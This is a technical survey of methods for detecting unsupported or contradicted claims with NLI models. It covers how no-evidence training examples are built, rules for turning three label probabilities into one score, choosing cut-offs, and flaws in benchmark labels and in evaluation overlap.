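The standard NLI version of FEVER comes from *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (Nie, Chen and Bansal, 2018). For supported and refuted claims, they used the evidence the annotators chose. For NEI claims, they sampled three to five sentences from those their own retrieval model selected. Hugging Face hosts a copy that renames refuted claims "contradiction" and NEI claims "neutral", so the data looks like any other NLI dataset.

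A model could use this difference as a shortcut. About 83% of FEVER's claims need only one sentence of evidence, so a premise with several sentences would often indicate NEI. Yin and colleagues instead report that the premises for supported and refuted claims also contain randomly sampled sentences, which would make length less informative. But a person would still have chosen at least one sentence in those premises, while a retrieval model would have chosen every sentence in the NEI premises.

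A classifier can't always guess the label from the premise alone. In one row of Hugging Face's *nli fever*, the claim is that the band System of a Down "briefly disbanded in limbo". The NEI premise is a single sentence that dates the band's break-up to August 2006. The example is also hard because the premise repeats most of the claim. Training a classifier on only the premises would show how much they reveal about the label across the whole dataset.

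When Nie and colleagues trained on NEI evidence chosen by a simpler word-matching method instead of their retrieval model, NEI-F1 fell from 0.633 to 0.563. The test evidence still came from the retrieval model, which suggests that NEI examples work best when the same search method supplies evidence for training and for use.

VitaminC largely avoids the problem, because the two versions of an edited sentence are usually similar in length and style.

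### Removing part of valid evidence

Another method starts with evidence that settles a claim and removes part of the evidence. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues used this method in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) to test BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT models trained on FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC. They deleted whole sentences or optional parts of sentences, such as dates, adjectives and subordinate clauses, so the remaining text stayed grammatical.

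In one example, the claim is that *The Endless River* is an album by a band formed in 1967. One sentence of evidence identifies the band as Pink Floyd, and another says the band was formed in 1965. Deleting the second sentence means the evidence no longer refutes the claim. Other deletions don't change whether the evidence is sufficient. For example, the evidence that Efraim Diveroli was sentenced to federal prison still supports that claim after the length of his prison term is removed.

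Because the effect of deletion varies, annotators judged whether the remaining text was still sufficient. Atanasova and colleagues used only examples that all three models had classified correctly before the deletion and collected 1,000 cases for each pattern of agreement among the models.

| The models' verdicts after deletion | Evidence still sufficient | Evidence insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| All three: still sufficient | 570 | 430 |
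| Divided | 177 | 823 |
| All three: insufficient | 28 | 972 |

When all three models agreed that evidence was missing, they were almost always right, but when they agreed that nothing important was missing, they were wrong 43% of the time. The failure rate was highest for sentences deleted from HoVer's multi-step evidence, at 156 of 200 cases. Missing dates were the easiest to notice (63% detected) and missing adverbs the hardest (21%).

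Atanasova and colleagues then used the models' reliable verdicts to make training data. They added a shortened text as an NEI example if the two models not being trained both judged it insufficient. They also took an irrelevant sentence that shared many words with the claim. They added it to the full evidence without changing the original label, and also used it alone as another NEI example, so that a model could not rely on the sentence's presence.

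The table gives F1 averaged over the labels, for the three models voting together.

| Dataset | Deletion test, before | Deletion test, after | Ordinary test, before | Ordinary test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.614 | 0.693 | 0.888 | 0.891 |
| HoVer | 0.659 | 0.791 | 0.827 | 0.837 |
| VitaminC | 0.668 | 0.786 | 0.860 | 0.861 |

Scores on the ordinary tests barely rose despite the improvement, so those tests would probably also fail to reveal that a model is poor at detecting missing evidence. The gains on the deletion test may not carry over fully to other kinds of NEI, because the training and test examples were made with the same deletion method.

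Deletion suits summarisation well because the source stays on topic and keeps its style, and because the method needs only a supported claim and its source. The main difficulty, as with MiniCheck's data, is that the remaining text may still support the claim, for instance when an article states the same fact twice.

### A procedure for building and reporting NEI examples

These results suggest the following steps for a team that wants a reliable no-evidence label.

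1. Choose constructions that match what the detector will receive. For whole articles, delete the supporting sentences from the source. For a detector that searches for evidence, use passages that its own search returns. Placeholders belong in the training data only if the search can come back empty.
2. Make the premises look alike across labels, with similar lengths, sources and formatting. If the NEI premises contain retrieved sentences, add retrieved sentences to the other premises too.
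3. Put every version of a claim in the same split, so that a model can't succeed by remembering the claim.
4. Have people check the test examples without seeing the intended label, and relabel or remove those that the evidence settles.
5. Train one classifier on the evidence alone and another on simple features such as length and word overlap. Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *PECO*, describe NLI datasets in which one sentence of a pair is enough to predict the label. If either classifier does well, rebuild the examples. If both fail, shortcuts may remain, because some patterns appear only when a model sees both texts, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated on SNLI.
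6. Test each model on constructions that it did not see in training. Qiu and colleagues recommend at least one easy construction as a control and one hard construction that people have checked.
7. Report NEI results separately for each construction, including how often the model calls insufficient evidence supported or refuted. Give the number of hand-checked examples and an interval for small samples. Report results for supported and refuted claims as well, since a model that overuses NEI will otherwise look excellent.

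## Turning three probabilities into one score

For each pair of texts, an NLI model returns probabilities for entailment (e), neutral (n) and contradiction (c), which add up to 1. A detector usually needs a single score for ranking or comparing with a cut-off. Many detectors use only e, while others use e − c, c alone or a learned combination. This choice determines whether a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts scores like a supported claim, like a contradicted one, or somewhere in between.

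### Five simple rules

*MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) compares five formulas for turning an NLI model's three probabilities into one score. A higher score should mean a more consistent claim. The table applies the formulas to three claims about a source that reads "The library lends books and tools," using invented probabilities.

| | "The library lends tools." | "The library opens on Sundays." | "The library lends only books." |
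|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Probabilities (e, n, c) | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.85 |
| e | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| −c | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.85 |
| e − c | 0.88 | 0.00 | −0.80 |
| e − n | 0.82 | −0.85 | −0.05 |
| e − n − 2c | 0.78 | −0.95 | −1.75 |

Entailment alone rejects both bad claims but doesn't distinguish them. Contradiction alone ranks the Sunday claim just below the supported one, so almost any cut-off that rejects the false claim about books also accepts the Sunday claim. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) uses 1 − c, on the grounds that detecting hallucinations requires checking for contradictions. This is reasonable for a detector that should tolerate additions, but not for one that follows the strict definition of consistency.

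Subtracting contradiction from entailment (e − c) scores an unsupported claim between a supported one and a contradicted one. Subtracting neutral instead gives e − n, which equals 2e + c − 1 because n = 1 − e − c. If two claims have equal entailment, the one the source contradicts more strongly therefore scores higher. The last formula simplifies to 2e − c − 1, which ranks claims the same way as e − c/2.

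For summaries compared directly with their source, Chen and Eger found that −c worked best, but their tests favour it because many of the errors they planted were changed numbers, swapped names and added negations, which tend to produce contradictions. Their human ratings covered coherence, fluency and relevance as well as consistency. For summaries compared with a human-written reference, e − c worked best, with the summary as the premise.

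### Letting a model choose the labels

The learned version of SummaC, which scores sentence pairs, normally uses only entailment probabilities. Laban and colleagues retrained it with every combination of the three labels, using three NLI models. The table gives average balanced accuracy on their benchmark.

| Probabilities used | MNLI + VitaminC | ANLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 74.4% | 69.2% | 72.6% |
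| Neutral | 71.2% | 55.8% | 66.4% |
| Contradiction | 72.5% | 69.2% | 72.6% |
| Entailment and neutral | 73.1% | 69.6% | 72.6% |
| Entailment and contradiction | 74.0% | 70.2% | 73.0% |
| Neutral and contradiction | 72.5% | 69.2% | 72.6% |
| All three | 74.0% | 69.7% | 73.0% |

Adding contradiction to entailment gains 1.0 point with the ANLI model and 0.4 with the MNLI model, but loses 0.4 with the best model. These differences are too small to support a firm conclusion. Laban and colleagues don't explain the several exact ties in the table, which are surprising because the detectors were trained separately and their results were averaged over six datasets.

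The best model reaches 71.2% using only the neutral probability, perhaps because a supported summary sentence usually has at least one source sentence to which it is clearly not neutral. A contradicted sentence usually does too, so neutral probabilities can show that the source addresses a claim but not whether the source agrees with it.

Papers also give two different scoring rules for the basic version of SummaC, and a cut-off chosen for one won't suit the other. The original paper describes the score as entailment alone. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) describes it as entailment minus contradiction. *Detecting Errors through Ensembling Prompts (DEEP)* (Chandler, Surve and Su, 2024) gives its range as −1 to 1, which fits subtraction.

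### Where subtracting contradiction helps

Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023) provide the most detailed evidence on e − c in *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*. They started with a DeBERTa model trained on five NLI datasets, gave it whole texts, and tested three changes on nine of the datasets in *TRUE*.

The first change was to score texts by e − c instead of e. The second was Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the model 15 times with different parts randomly switched off and averages the results. The third was further training on ANLI examples that began with a conversational phrase such as "I am not sure, but", with their labels unchanged. The table shows how many points of AUC each change added by itself, with a 95% interval for the first.

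| Dataset | e − c | 95% interval | Dropout | Added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | +0.3 | 0.0 to +0.5 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| MNBM | −0.8 | −2.1 to +0.5 | +2.1 | 0.0 |
| SummEval | +1.0 | +0.7 to +1.3 | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| QAGS-X | +0.3 | −0.4 to +0.9 | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| QAGS-C | +1.2 | +0.5 to +2.0 | −0.1 | +3.5 |
| BEGIN | −1.1 | −3.0 to +0.6 | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| DialFact | +9.1 | +8.3 to +9.9 | +1.3 | +3.3 |
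| Q² data | +6.5 | +5.1 to +7.9 | 0.0 | +4.2 |
| PAWS | +0.4 | +0.3 to +0.5 | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| Average | +1.9 | +1.6 to +2.2 | +0.8 | +1.6 |

The average gain of 1.9 points comes almost entirely from two dialogue datasets, DialFact and the Q² data. The other seven gain about 0.2 points on average. Among the summary datasets, only SummEval and QAGS-C, both based on CNN/DailyMail, show a reliable improvement, of about one point each.

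Steen and colleagues examined the score distributions to see why the rule helped. About 2,700 consistent texts had an entailment probability near zero, so e alone did not separate them from the inconsistent texts. Using e − c did, because the model classed almost all of them as neutral, while nearly all the texts it classed as contradictory were inconsistent. DialFact and PAWS supply 70% of the examples in these nine datasets, so the pattern may be less true of summaries.

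A dialogue from the Q² data shows how a consistent text can be neutral. The source states that American pancakes are similar to Scotch pancakes or drop scones. The reply is "yes, i love american pancakes, they are like scotch pancakes". Nothing in the source supports the speaker's love of pancakes, so the correct NLI label for the whole reply is neutral. The annotators labelled it consistent because they did not expect a personal remark to have a source. Entailment alone ranks this reply at the bottom with the false ones, whereas e − c ranks it in the middle.

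The original model generally had trouble with personal remarks. On the Q² data, its scores correlated with use of the word "I" (−0.32), while the human labels barely did (−0.03). All three changes together weakened the model's correlation to −0.19. The effects of the added phrases and e − c probably overlap, since both help with this kind of reply.

Summaries rarely contain personal remarks, and subtracting the contradiction probability can make their ranking worse. Suppose the model gives a consistent summary probabilities of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30 for entailment, neutral and contradiction, and an unsupported one 0.30, 0.69 and 0.01. Entailment alone ranks them correctly, but e − c gives the consistent summary 0.20 and the unsupported one 0.29. This may have happened on MNBM, where most errors in the XSum summaries are added material.

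With all three changes, average AUC rose from 79.8% to 83.2%. T5-11B, which is about 30 times larger and was trained on ANLI, averaged 81.5% but still did better on all five summary datasets. Leaving out dropout lowered the average by only half a point and reduced the runs per text from 15 to one. Steen and colleagues couldn't test whether the changes would help a model as large as T5-11B.

For a detector with a no-evidence label, the distribution of scores may matter more than the gain in AUC. The distribution suggests that a "contradiction" prediction from a sound NLI model is strong evidence of an error, while a "neutral" prediction is much weaker evidence. A team could reject contradicted claims automatically and send neutral ones to a reviewer.

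### Contradiction between sampled answers

SelfCheckGPT, a detector from 2023, uses the contradiction probability because it has no source to check against. It asks the language model the same question several times, on the theory that invented details will vary between answers. In the NLI variant, each extra answer serves as a premise and each sentence of the original answer as a hypothesis. A sentence's score is its average contradiction probability across the extra answers.

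Entailment would be a poor score here, since another answer may leave out a true detail. The original SelfCheckGPT uses contradiction instead, but it removes neutral before computing the score, which is c/(e + c), where e and c are the probabilities of entailment and contradiction. If another answer doesn't mention a detail and the model returns 0.01 for entailment, 0.96 for neutral and 0.03 for contradiction, the score is 0.75, which makes an omission look like a serious conflict.

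*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that uses the plain contradiction probability and scores an answer by its worst sentence. The test used five extra answers and four recent open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. AUC ranged from 59% to 70% on XSum summaries and from 63% to 74% on question answering, but only from 50% to 56% on scientific reasoning. These results depend on labels from GPT-4o-mini. The method also misses errors that the language model repeats every time, because its answers then don't contradict each other. A better NLI model wouldn't fix this.

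### When one claim decides the verdict

HallDetect, released in August 2026 and described in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, applies e − c to individual claims. A small language model extracts up to ten claims from a response. The program divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives up to 31 overlapping chunks, and a DeBERTa model compares each claim with every chunk. The score for a claim is

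Score = (highest e in any chunk) − (highest c in any chunk)

The two maxima can come from different chunks. HallDetect combines the claim scores with a geometric mean, the nth root of their product, and flags the response if the mean is 0.5 or lower. If any claim scores zero or less, it sets the mean to zero, so one contradicted claim is enough to flag the whole response.

The rule doesn't require confidence, although the paper describes it as a penalty for a confidently contradicted claim. In the paper's example, a summary states that new railway stations will have underground parking, which the source never mentions. The claim gets 0.06 for entailment and 0.21 for contradiction, so its score is −0.15 and the response is flagged. A reviewer can see from the two probabilities that the claim is unsupported, but the final score is the same as for a direct contradiction.

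Neutral claims score close to zero, so a tiny difference in score can change the verdict. Suppose nine of ten claims score 0.90 and the tenth is neutral. If the tenth scores −0.01, HallDetect flags the response. If it scores 0.02, the geometric mean is about 0.62 and the response passes.

Taking the highest contradiction probability from many chunks also increases the risk of false alarms. If each of 31 chunks had an independent 1% chance of appearing to contradict a true claim, at least one would do so 27% of the time. The chunks overlap, so the real risk is different, but NLI models also tend to mistake unrelated text for contradiction, which increases it.

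The paper compares HallDetect with a baseline in which the same DeBERTa model reads the whole source and response, and the score is 1 − e. Both methods used a fixed cut-off of 0.5. The ranges cover three language models used to extract claims.

| Dataset | Plain NLI, F1 | HallDetect, F1 | HallDetect, precision | HallDetect, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS-CNN/DM (news summaries) | 0.638 | 0.734–0.771 | 0.580–0.643 | 0.961–1.000 |
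| TofuEval (dialogue summaries) | 0.286 | 0.333–0.362 | 0.209–0.224 | 0.818–0.947 |
| Falsesum (planted errors) | 0.465 | 0.678–0.731 | 0.533–0.623 | 0.864–0.952 |
| PubMedQA (medical answers) | 0.429 | 0.455–0.672 | 0.305–0.512 | 0.893–0.980 |

HallDetect has a higher F1 on every dataset, but much of the gain may come from flagging more. In the *TRUE* copy of QAGS-CNN/DM, 51.9% of the summaries are inconsistent. If the share is the same here, a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.68, and the published precision and recall would imply a balanced accuracy of about 70% for plain NLI and 61% to 69% for HallDetect. Plain NLI had a precision of 0.833 and a recall of 0.517, so a different cut-off might have caught many more errors. The paper leaves comparisons across cut-offs to future work, as well as tests that would separate the effects of extracting claims and dividing the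 source.

HallDetect suits audits where missing an error is much worse than checking a sound response, but nearly four in five of its alarms on TofuEval were false.

### What mislabelled neutral pairs do to the scores

Every rule that uses c relies on the model distinguishing contradiction from neutral. A detector trained with neutral pairs labelled as contradictions, as in LIM-RA's mapping, may be unable to do this. Suppose this training leaves e unchanged but moves two-thirds of the neutral probability to contradiction. The table shows the effect on the three library claims and on the pancake reply, whose invented starting probabilities are 0.08, 0.90 and 0.02.

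| Text | c, before | c, after | e − c, before | e − c, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claim | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Unsupported claim | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Contradicted claim | 0.85 | 0.92 | −0.80 | −0.87 |
| Pancake reply (consistent) | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.06 | −0.54 |

The pancake reply and the claim about Sunday opening now both look like contradictions. A cut-off of −0.3, which previously rejected only the contradicted claim, now rejects three of the four texts. In SelfCheckGPT, extra answers that omit a detail would count against that detail.

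The damage to rankings follows from a little algebra. If a share t of the neutral probability moves to contradiction, the new score is

e − [c + t(1 − e − c)] = (1 + t)e − (1 − t)c − t

With t at two-thirds, this ranks texts in the same order as e − c/5, so contradiction has lost four-fifths of its weight relative to entailment. With t at 1, it ranks them by entailment alone. On data like DialFact, the detector would lose most or all of the benefit that Steen and colleagues found.

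A detector that uses contradiction alone might appear to improve. With t at two-thirds, −c after the faulty training ranks texts in the same order as e − c/2 did before it, so it catches unsupported claims that it used to miss. On a benchmark of summaries with only two labels, the faulty training could raise the AUC while making the no-evidence label useless. Entailment alone is unaffected in this example.

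### Setting and checking a cut-off

NLI scores often aren't reliable probabilities, so 0.5 isn't necessarily the right cut-off. In *HalluScan*, 74% of the NLI detector's scores fell between 0.9 and 1.0, whatever the true label. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability and how often the prediction is right, was 0.368, so a score of 0.9 can't be read as a 90% chance.

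Researchers usually choose the cut-off on labelled validation examples and then keep it fixed. Faujdar and Kadvani used 1,000 validation examples for each task and tested the cut-off on 2,000 others. They chose the cut-off with the highest Youden index, which is the share of inconsistent texts flagged minus the share of consistent texts flagged. Adding one to this index and halving the sum gives balanced accuracy, so the same cut-off maximises both.

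Choosing the cut-off by F1 can favor flagging everything. On summaries in Faujdar and Kadvani's main test, BERTScore, a measure of word similarity, had the highest F1, 0.658. It flagged 99% of the inconsistent summaries, but its AUC was 46.9%, worse than guessing.

The validation examples should come from the texts the detector will check. Chandler and colleagues tested five detectors on summaries by recent models and found that the best cut-off for each varied widely between datasets. Balanced accuracy fell substantially when they set the cut-off on other datasets or at the middle of the score range. Many published results, including SummaC's, use a separate cut-off for each test dataset, so a team without labelled examples of its own should expect worse performance.

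If missing an error is a serious problem, a team can set a target recall instead. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) uses conformal calibration, which needs only examples known to be inconsistent. With 99 such examples and a target recall of 90%, the team sets the cut-off at the tenth-highest consistency score. A new inconsistent text then has at least a 90% chance of scoring at or below the cut-off. At the same target with n examples, the cut-off's rank from the top is 0.1 × (n + 1), rounded down. The guarantee holds only if new errors resemble the old ones, and it doesn't limit false alarms.

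A no-evidence label requires a second cut-off, because one score doesn't contain enough information. A claim with 0.05 for both entailment and contradiction has the same e − c, zero, as a claim with 0.45 for both, although the source barely addresses the first and seems to conflict with itself on the second. A simple alternative is to accept a claim if e is high enough, call it contradicted if e is too low and c is high enough, and otherwise return "no evidence". The cut-off for e can be set using two-label data, but the one for c needs examples that distinguish neutral from contradiction.

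A team should check the cut-offs by applying them unchanged to new examples. Besides measuring recall for each class, it should consider the expected share of inconsistent texts, because the reliability of an alarm depends on both. If a detector catches 80% of inconsistent texts and wrongly flags 10% of consistent ones, 89% of its alarms are correct when half the texts are inconsistent, but only 52% are correct when 12% of the texts are inconsistent, which is roughly the share in the FactCC test set. The team should repeat the check whenever it changes the NLI model, the way it splits texts or the model that writes the summaries, since any of these can shift the scores.

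## Checking the test labels and the evaluation

A detector built from NLI data has transferred successfully if it catches both contradictions and unsupported additions in texts unlike its training data. A high score on a two-label benchmark doesn't prove this, because the benchmark may contain mostly one kind of error or overlap with the training data, and some of its labels may be wrong or open to dispute.

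### One score for two kinds of error

Suppose detector A catches 90% of contradictions and 40% of unsupported additions, while detector B catches 40% of contradictions and 90% of unsupported additions. Both wrongly flag 10% of consistent summaries. The table compares them on two test sets, each with 100 consistent and 100 inconsistent summaries.

| Inconsistent summaries | A catches | B catches | Balanced accuracy, A | Balanced accuracy, B |
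|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 contradictions, 50 additions | 65 | 65 | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| 20 contradictions, 80 additions | 50 | 80 | 70% | 85% |

Both detectors score the same on the first test set, although A misses most additions and B misses most contradictions. On the second, B scores 15 points higher, but A would lead by 15 points if the proportions of additions and contradictions were reversed.

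AUC has the same weakness. If a share q of the inconsistent texts are contradictions, the overall AUC is q times the AUC for contradictions plus (1 − q) times the AUC for additions.

An evaluation should report recall separately for contradictions and additions, with the number of examples of each. It should also report how many consistent texts the detector flags, because flagging more texts raises recall for every kind of error. If the detector has a no-evidence label, the evaluation should also report which label it gave to the errors it caught.

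### Test sets that record the type of error

Huang and colleagues noted in 2021 that consistency metrics did not distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic errors, although some of the test data did. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine annotated collections of news summaries into a benchmark called AggreFact. One collection, XSumFaith, comes from Maynez and colleagues, whose trained annotators marked the wrong words in XSum summaries as intrinsic or extrinsic. In another, FRANK, crowdworkers gave each sentence a more specific label, such as a wrong entity or material from outside the article.

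Tang and colleagues found 98 summaries that were labelled consistent in one collection and inconsistent in the other. The error types don't match well either. For instance, some of FRANK's entity errors were extrinsic, meaning they introduced material from outside the article, although FRANK has a separate category for such material.

Neither scheme records whether the source contradicts the claim. RAGTruth is more useful because it marks each error as a conflict or as baseless information, in answers, news summaries and descriptions of structured data written by six language models. These categories roughly correspond to the inference labels contradiction and neutral. The match is looser for errors labelled subtle conflicts, which change the source's meaning without directly contradicting it.

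Researchers often discard this information. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts a RAGTruth answer as hallucinated if it contains any type of error, and acknowledges that this ignores the differences between types. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) instead uses a version called RAGTruth-Enhance, which also records the source passage that refutes each contradicted claim. Researchers can use that passage to check whether a detector found the actual conflict or flagged the answer for some other reason.

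### Published results by error type

Tang and colleagues took summaries with a single type of error and measured how many of them each detector caught. The table combines their finer categories into intrinsic and extrinsic errors. QAFactEval is a question-based detector like QuestEval.

| Detector | CNN/DailyMail, intrinsic | CNN/DailyMail, extrinsic | XSum, intrinsic | XSum, extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
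| QuestEval | 59.7% | 70.8% | 38.7% | 49.6% |
| SummaC, basic | 67.5% | 78.2% | 54.0% | 45.3% |
| SummaC, learned | 63.4% | 70.2% | 55.8% | 65.1% |
| QAFactEval | 55.1% | 73.4% | 70.9% | 64.3% |

All four detectors caught more extrinsic than intrinsic errors on CNN/DailyMail, but QAFactEval and the basic version of SummaC caught more intrinsic errors on XSum. A detector's results on one collection therefore don't reliably predict which errors it will miss on another. About nine in ten of these summaries came from older summarisation systems, whose errors tend to be more obvious.

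The differences can be much larger on RAGTruth. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, trained a detector that hides each word of an answer, tries to recover it from the source, and flags the word if it can't do so confidently. In a manual check of words from 70 texts, the detector had caught 59 of 71 baseless words (83%) but only 9 of 41 conflicting ones (22%), possibly because a conflicting word usually has a closely related passage in the source, which makes it look recoverable. The sample is small, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

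The types of error a detector catches best depend on the task too. The detector in *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) also caught more baseless information than conflicts in question answering and summarisation, but it was best at catching evident conflicts when the source was structured data instead of ordinary text.

The mix of errors in a test set can change a detector's overall score. In *TofuEval*, Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) had language models summarise interviews and council meetings, focusing on either a main topic or one that the speakers barely discussed. The summaries of marginal topics contained much more added information. On sentences about council meetings, AlignScore's balanced accuracy was 61.2% for main topics and 78.6% for marginal ones, while the basic version of SummaC rose from 63.9% to 80.6%. The researchers suspect that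 this is because the detectors are relatively good at catching added information. Testing only on marginal topics would therefore greatly overestimate how well these detectors handle ordinary summaries.

The same study shows why recall alone is not enough to judge a detector. GPT-4 caught fewer errors of every type than the specialised detectors, but its balanced accuracy was usually higher, presumably because it wrongly flagged fewer consistent sentences.

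Separating true additions from false ones can also help. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) examined errors that language models failed to detect in summaries. For every model, the most common category was added information that was factually correct. The models mostly rated these facts as true, so they may have relied on their own knowledge instead of checking the source.

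### Training data that is also test data

PAWS, FEVER and VitaminC are among the eleven datasets in *TRUE*, and they also supply training data for AlignScore and LIM-RA. The NLI model in SummaC was trained on VitaminC. Wang and colleagues therefore reported two averages, one for all eleven datasets and one without these three.

| Detector | AUC, all eleven datasets | AUC, without PAWS, FEVER and VitaminC |
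|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| QAFactEval | 80.1% | 79.4% |
| SummaC | 82.5% | 78.7% |
| AlignScore | 86.2% | 82.0% |
| LIM-RA | 87.0% | 83.3% |

SummaC leads QAFactEval by 2.4 points on the full set but trails by 0.7 when the three datasets are removed. The scores of the two question-based detectors barely change, so the three datasets don't seem to be easier in general. SummaC, AlignScore and LIM-RA each lose about four points, probably because they no longer benefit from familiar data.

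Training on a dataset can raise a detector's score on that dataset's test set, even if the training and test examples are different. For example, a detector trained on FEVER can learn what FEVER's annotators meant by "refuted", which helps it on FEVER's test set. The score measures performance on familiar data, but a team checking new documents needs to know how well the detector works on unfamiliar data.

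Published averages for *TRUE* are also hard to compare, because the main average from Honovich and colleagues covers nine datasets, while Wang and colleagues report averages over eleven and over eight.

Benchmarks can also overlap with each other. FRANK, SummEval and the XSum summaries annotated by Maynez and colleagues appear in both *TRUE* and the SummaC benchmark, so good results on both are not fully independent evidence. But AlignScore's AUC on SummEval is 82.3% in the SummaC benchmark and 71.4% in *TRUE*, probably because the two prepare the data differently.

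*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends tuning a detector on one dataset, such as SQuAD, and testing it on another, such as RAGTruth. It also recommends comparing the detector with naive classifiers that use simple features of the training data. For an NLI-based detector, the safest test data comes from a source absent from both the NLI model's training data and any later fine-tuning data.

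### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Even a test set with no overlap can rank detectors wrongly if its labels are unreliable. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Verifying the Verifiers*, using 14 fact-checking datasets: the eleven in LLM-AggreFact, SciFact, HoVer, and CoverBench, which has complex sources such as tables.

They first used a language model to remove claims that no one could check without more context, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." This removed about 42% of the examples, and they removed another 3% that nearly copied the source. After balancing supported and unsupported claims, they had 1,749 examples.

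Four language models then judged every example. For about 40% of the examples, at least one model disagreed with the original label. Three more language models checked whether the reasoning behind these verdicts was complete, logically coherent and faithful. Only the 344 examples that passed all three checks went to human annotators.

Two of the researchers examined each case, which took about four minutes on average. They recorded whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether any point was debatable. If neither found anything debatable, they treated the original label as wrong when both judged the reasoning correct, and counted the case as a model error when both judged it incorrect. After a second round to correct annotation mistakes, they classed the remaining cases as ambiguous.

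The final count was 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous examples and 68 model errors. The wrong labels and ambiguous examples together made up about 16% of the 1,749 examples. Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the original datasets, because they had already filtered and balanced the data and did not inspect every example.

The table gives the main cause of ambiguity in each of the 159 cases.

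| Type of ambiguity | Share | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The source is incomplete or indirect, for instance because it omits a person's full name |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A word or sentence has more than one reasonable meaning |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The claim follows only if the reader knows something that the source doesn't state |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The verdict depends on how much rounding is acceptable |
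| Other | 2.5% | |

In one example, "Red Devils" and "United" both refer to Manchester United. A model treated the names as equivalent and accepted the claim, but an annotator who didn't know the nickname might reasonably reject it.

Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous examples and tested nine models again. The table gives the macro F1 of six of these models, which is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

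| Model | Before cleaning (rank) | After cleaning (rank) | Ambiguous examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0% (1) | 86.0% (1) | 26.7% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 73.4% (2) | 81.2% (5) | 30.9% |
| o1 | 72.7% (3) | 85.4% (2) | 9.4% |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8% (4) | 82.9% (3) | 8.7% |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7% (5) | 81.7% (4) | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0% (9) | 67.2% (9) | 13.5% |

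MiniCheck, the only specialised detector, fell from second to fifth. This drop may exaggerate its weakness, because people inspected an example only if a language model had disagreed with its original label. Every correction therefore matched at least one model's answer, while wrong labels that all four models agreed with stayed in the data. Seo and colleagues excluded those four models from the ranking to avoid bias, but closely related models remained, such as o1, which is from the same company as two of the four.

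The same selection helps to explain the very low scores on the ambiguous examples. Seo and colleagues suggest that the datasets treat ambiguous cases differently. But language models had also disagreed with the original labels on these examples, so similar models would be expected to score badly. The scores are therefore weak evidence of which models handle ambiguity well.

The cleaning reduced the number of unsupported claims from about 870 to 693 and raised the number of supported claims by about 20, so most of the corrections must have changed an unsupported claim to a supported one. Many of the errors may therefore lie on the boundary between neutral and entailment.

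### When annotators read the evidence differently

*Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version of AmbiFC, a fact-checking dataset that shows how often people disagree about real questions. Crowdworkers rewrote yes-or-no search queries as claims, and others compared each claim with sections of a Wikipedia article. One claim is that sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild Italian sausage. The article describes them as separate varieties that differ only in added basil, so a strict reader would refute the claim, but a shopper might accept it.

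Two workers read each section, and three more read it if either of the first two found evidence. All the workers agreed on 63,201 sections. The table shows how they disagreed on the others.

| Conflicting labels | Sections |
|---|---|
| Supported and neutral | 20,366 |
| Refuted and neutral | 10,778 |
| Supported and refuted | 6,248 |

About five in six of these disagreements involve neutral. That alone doesn't show that neutral is unusually difficult, because about 60% of sections in the final data are neutral. If workers had chosen labels at random in those proportions, nearly nine in ten disagreements would have involved neutral. The remaining one in six disagreements are more surprising, because they show that people often drew opposite conclusions from the same section.

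Some claims have no single answer. For example, a legal drinking age of 18 is correct for the UK but not for the US. Of the claims, 15% had both supporting and refuting sections. Of the sections labelled as refuting, 23% contained at least one supporting sentence. A detector that scores sentences separately and keeps the highest entailment probability could therefore accept a claim that the section as a whole refutes.

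Thorne, Glockner and colleagues combined the workers' answers into one label per section and dropped the 5% of annotations with the most uncertain labels. A detector's accuracy on the remaining labels doesn't show whether its mistakes fall on sections that people also found difficult.

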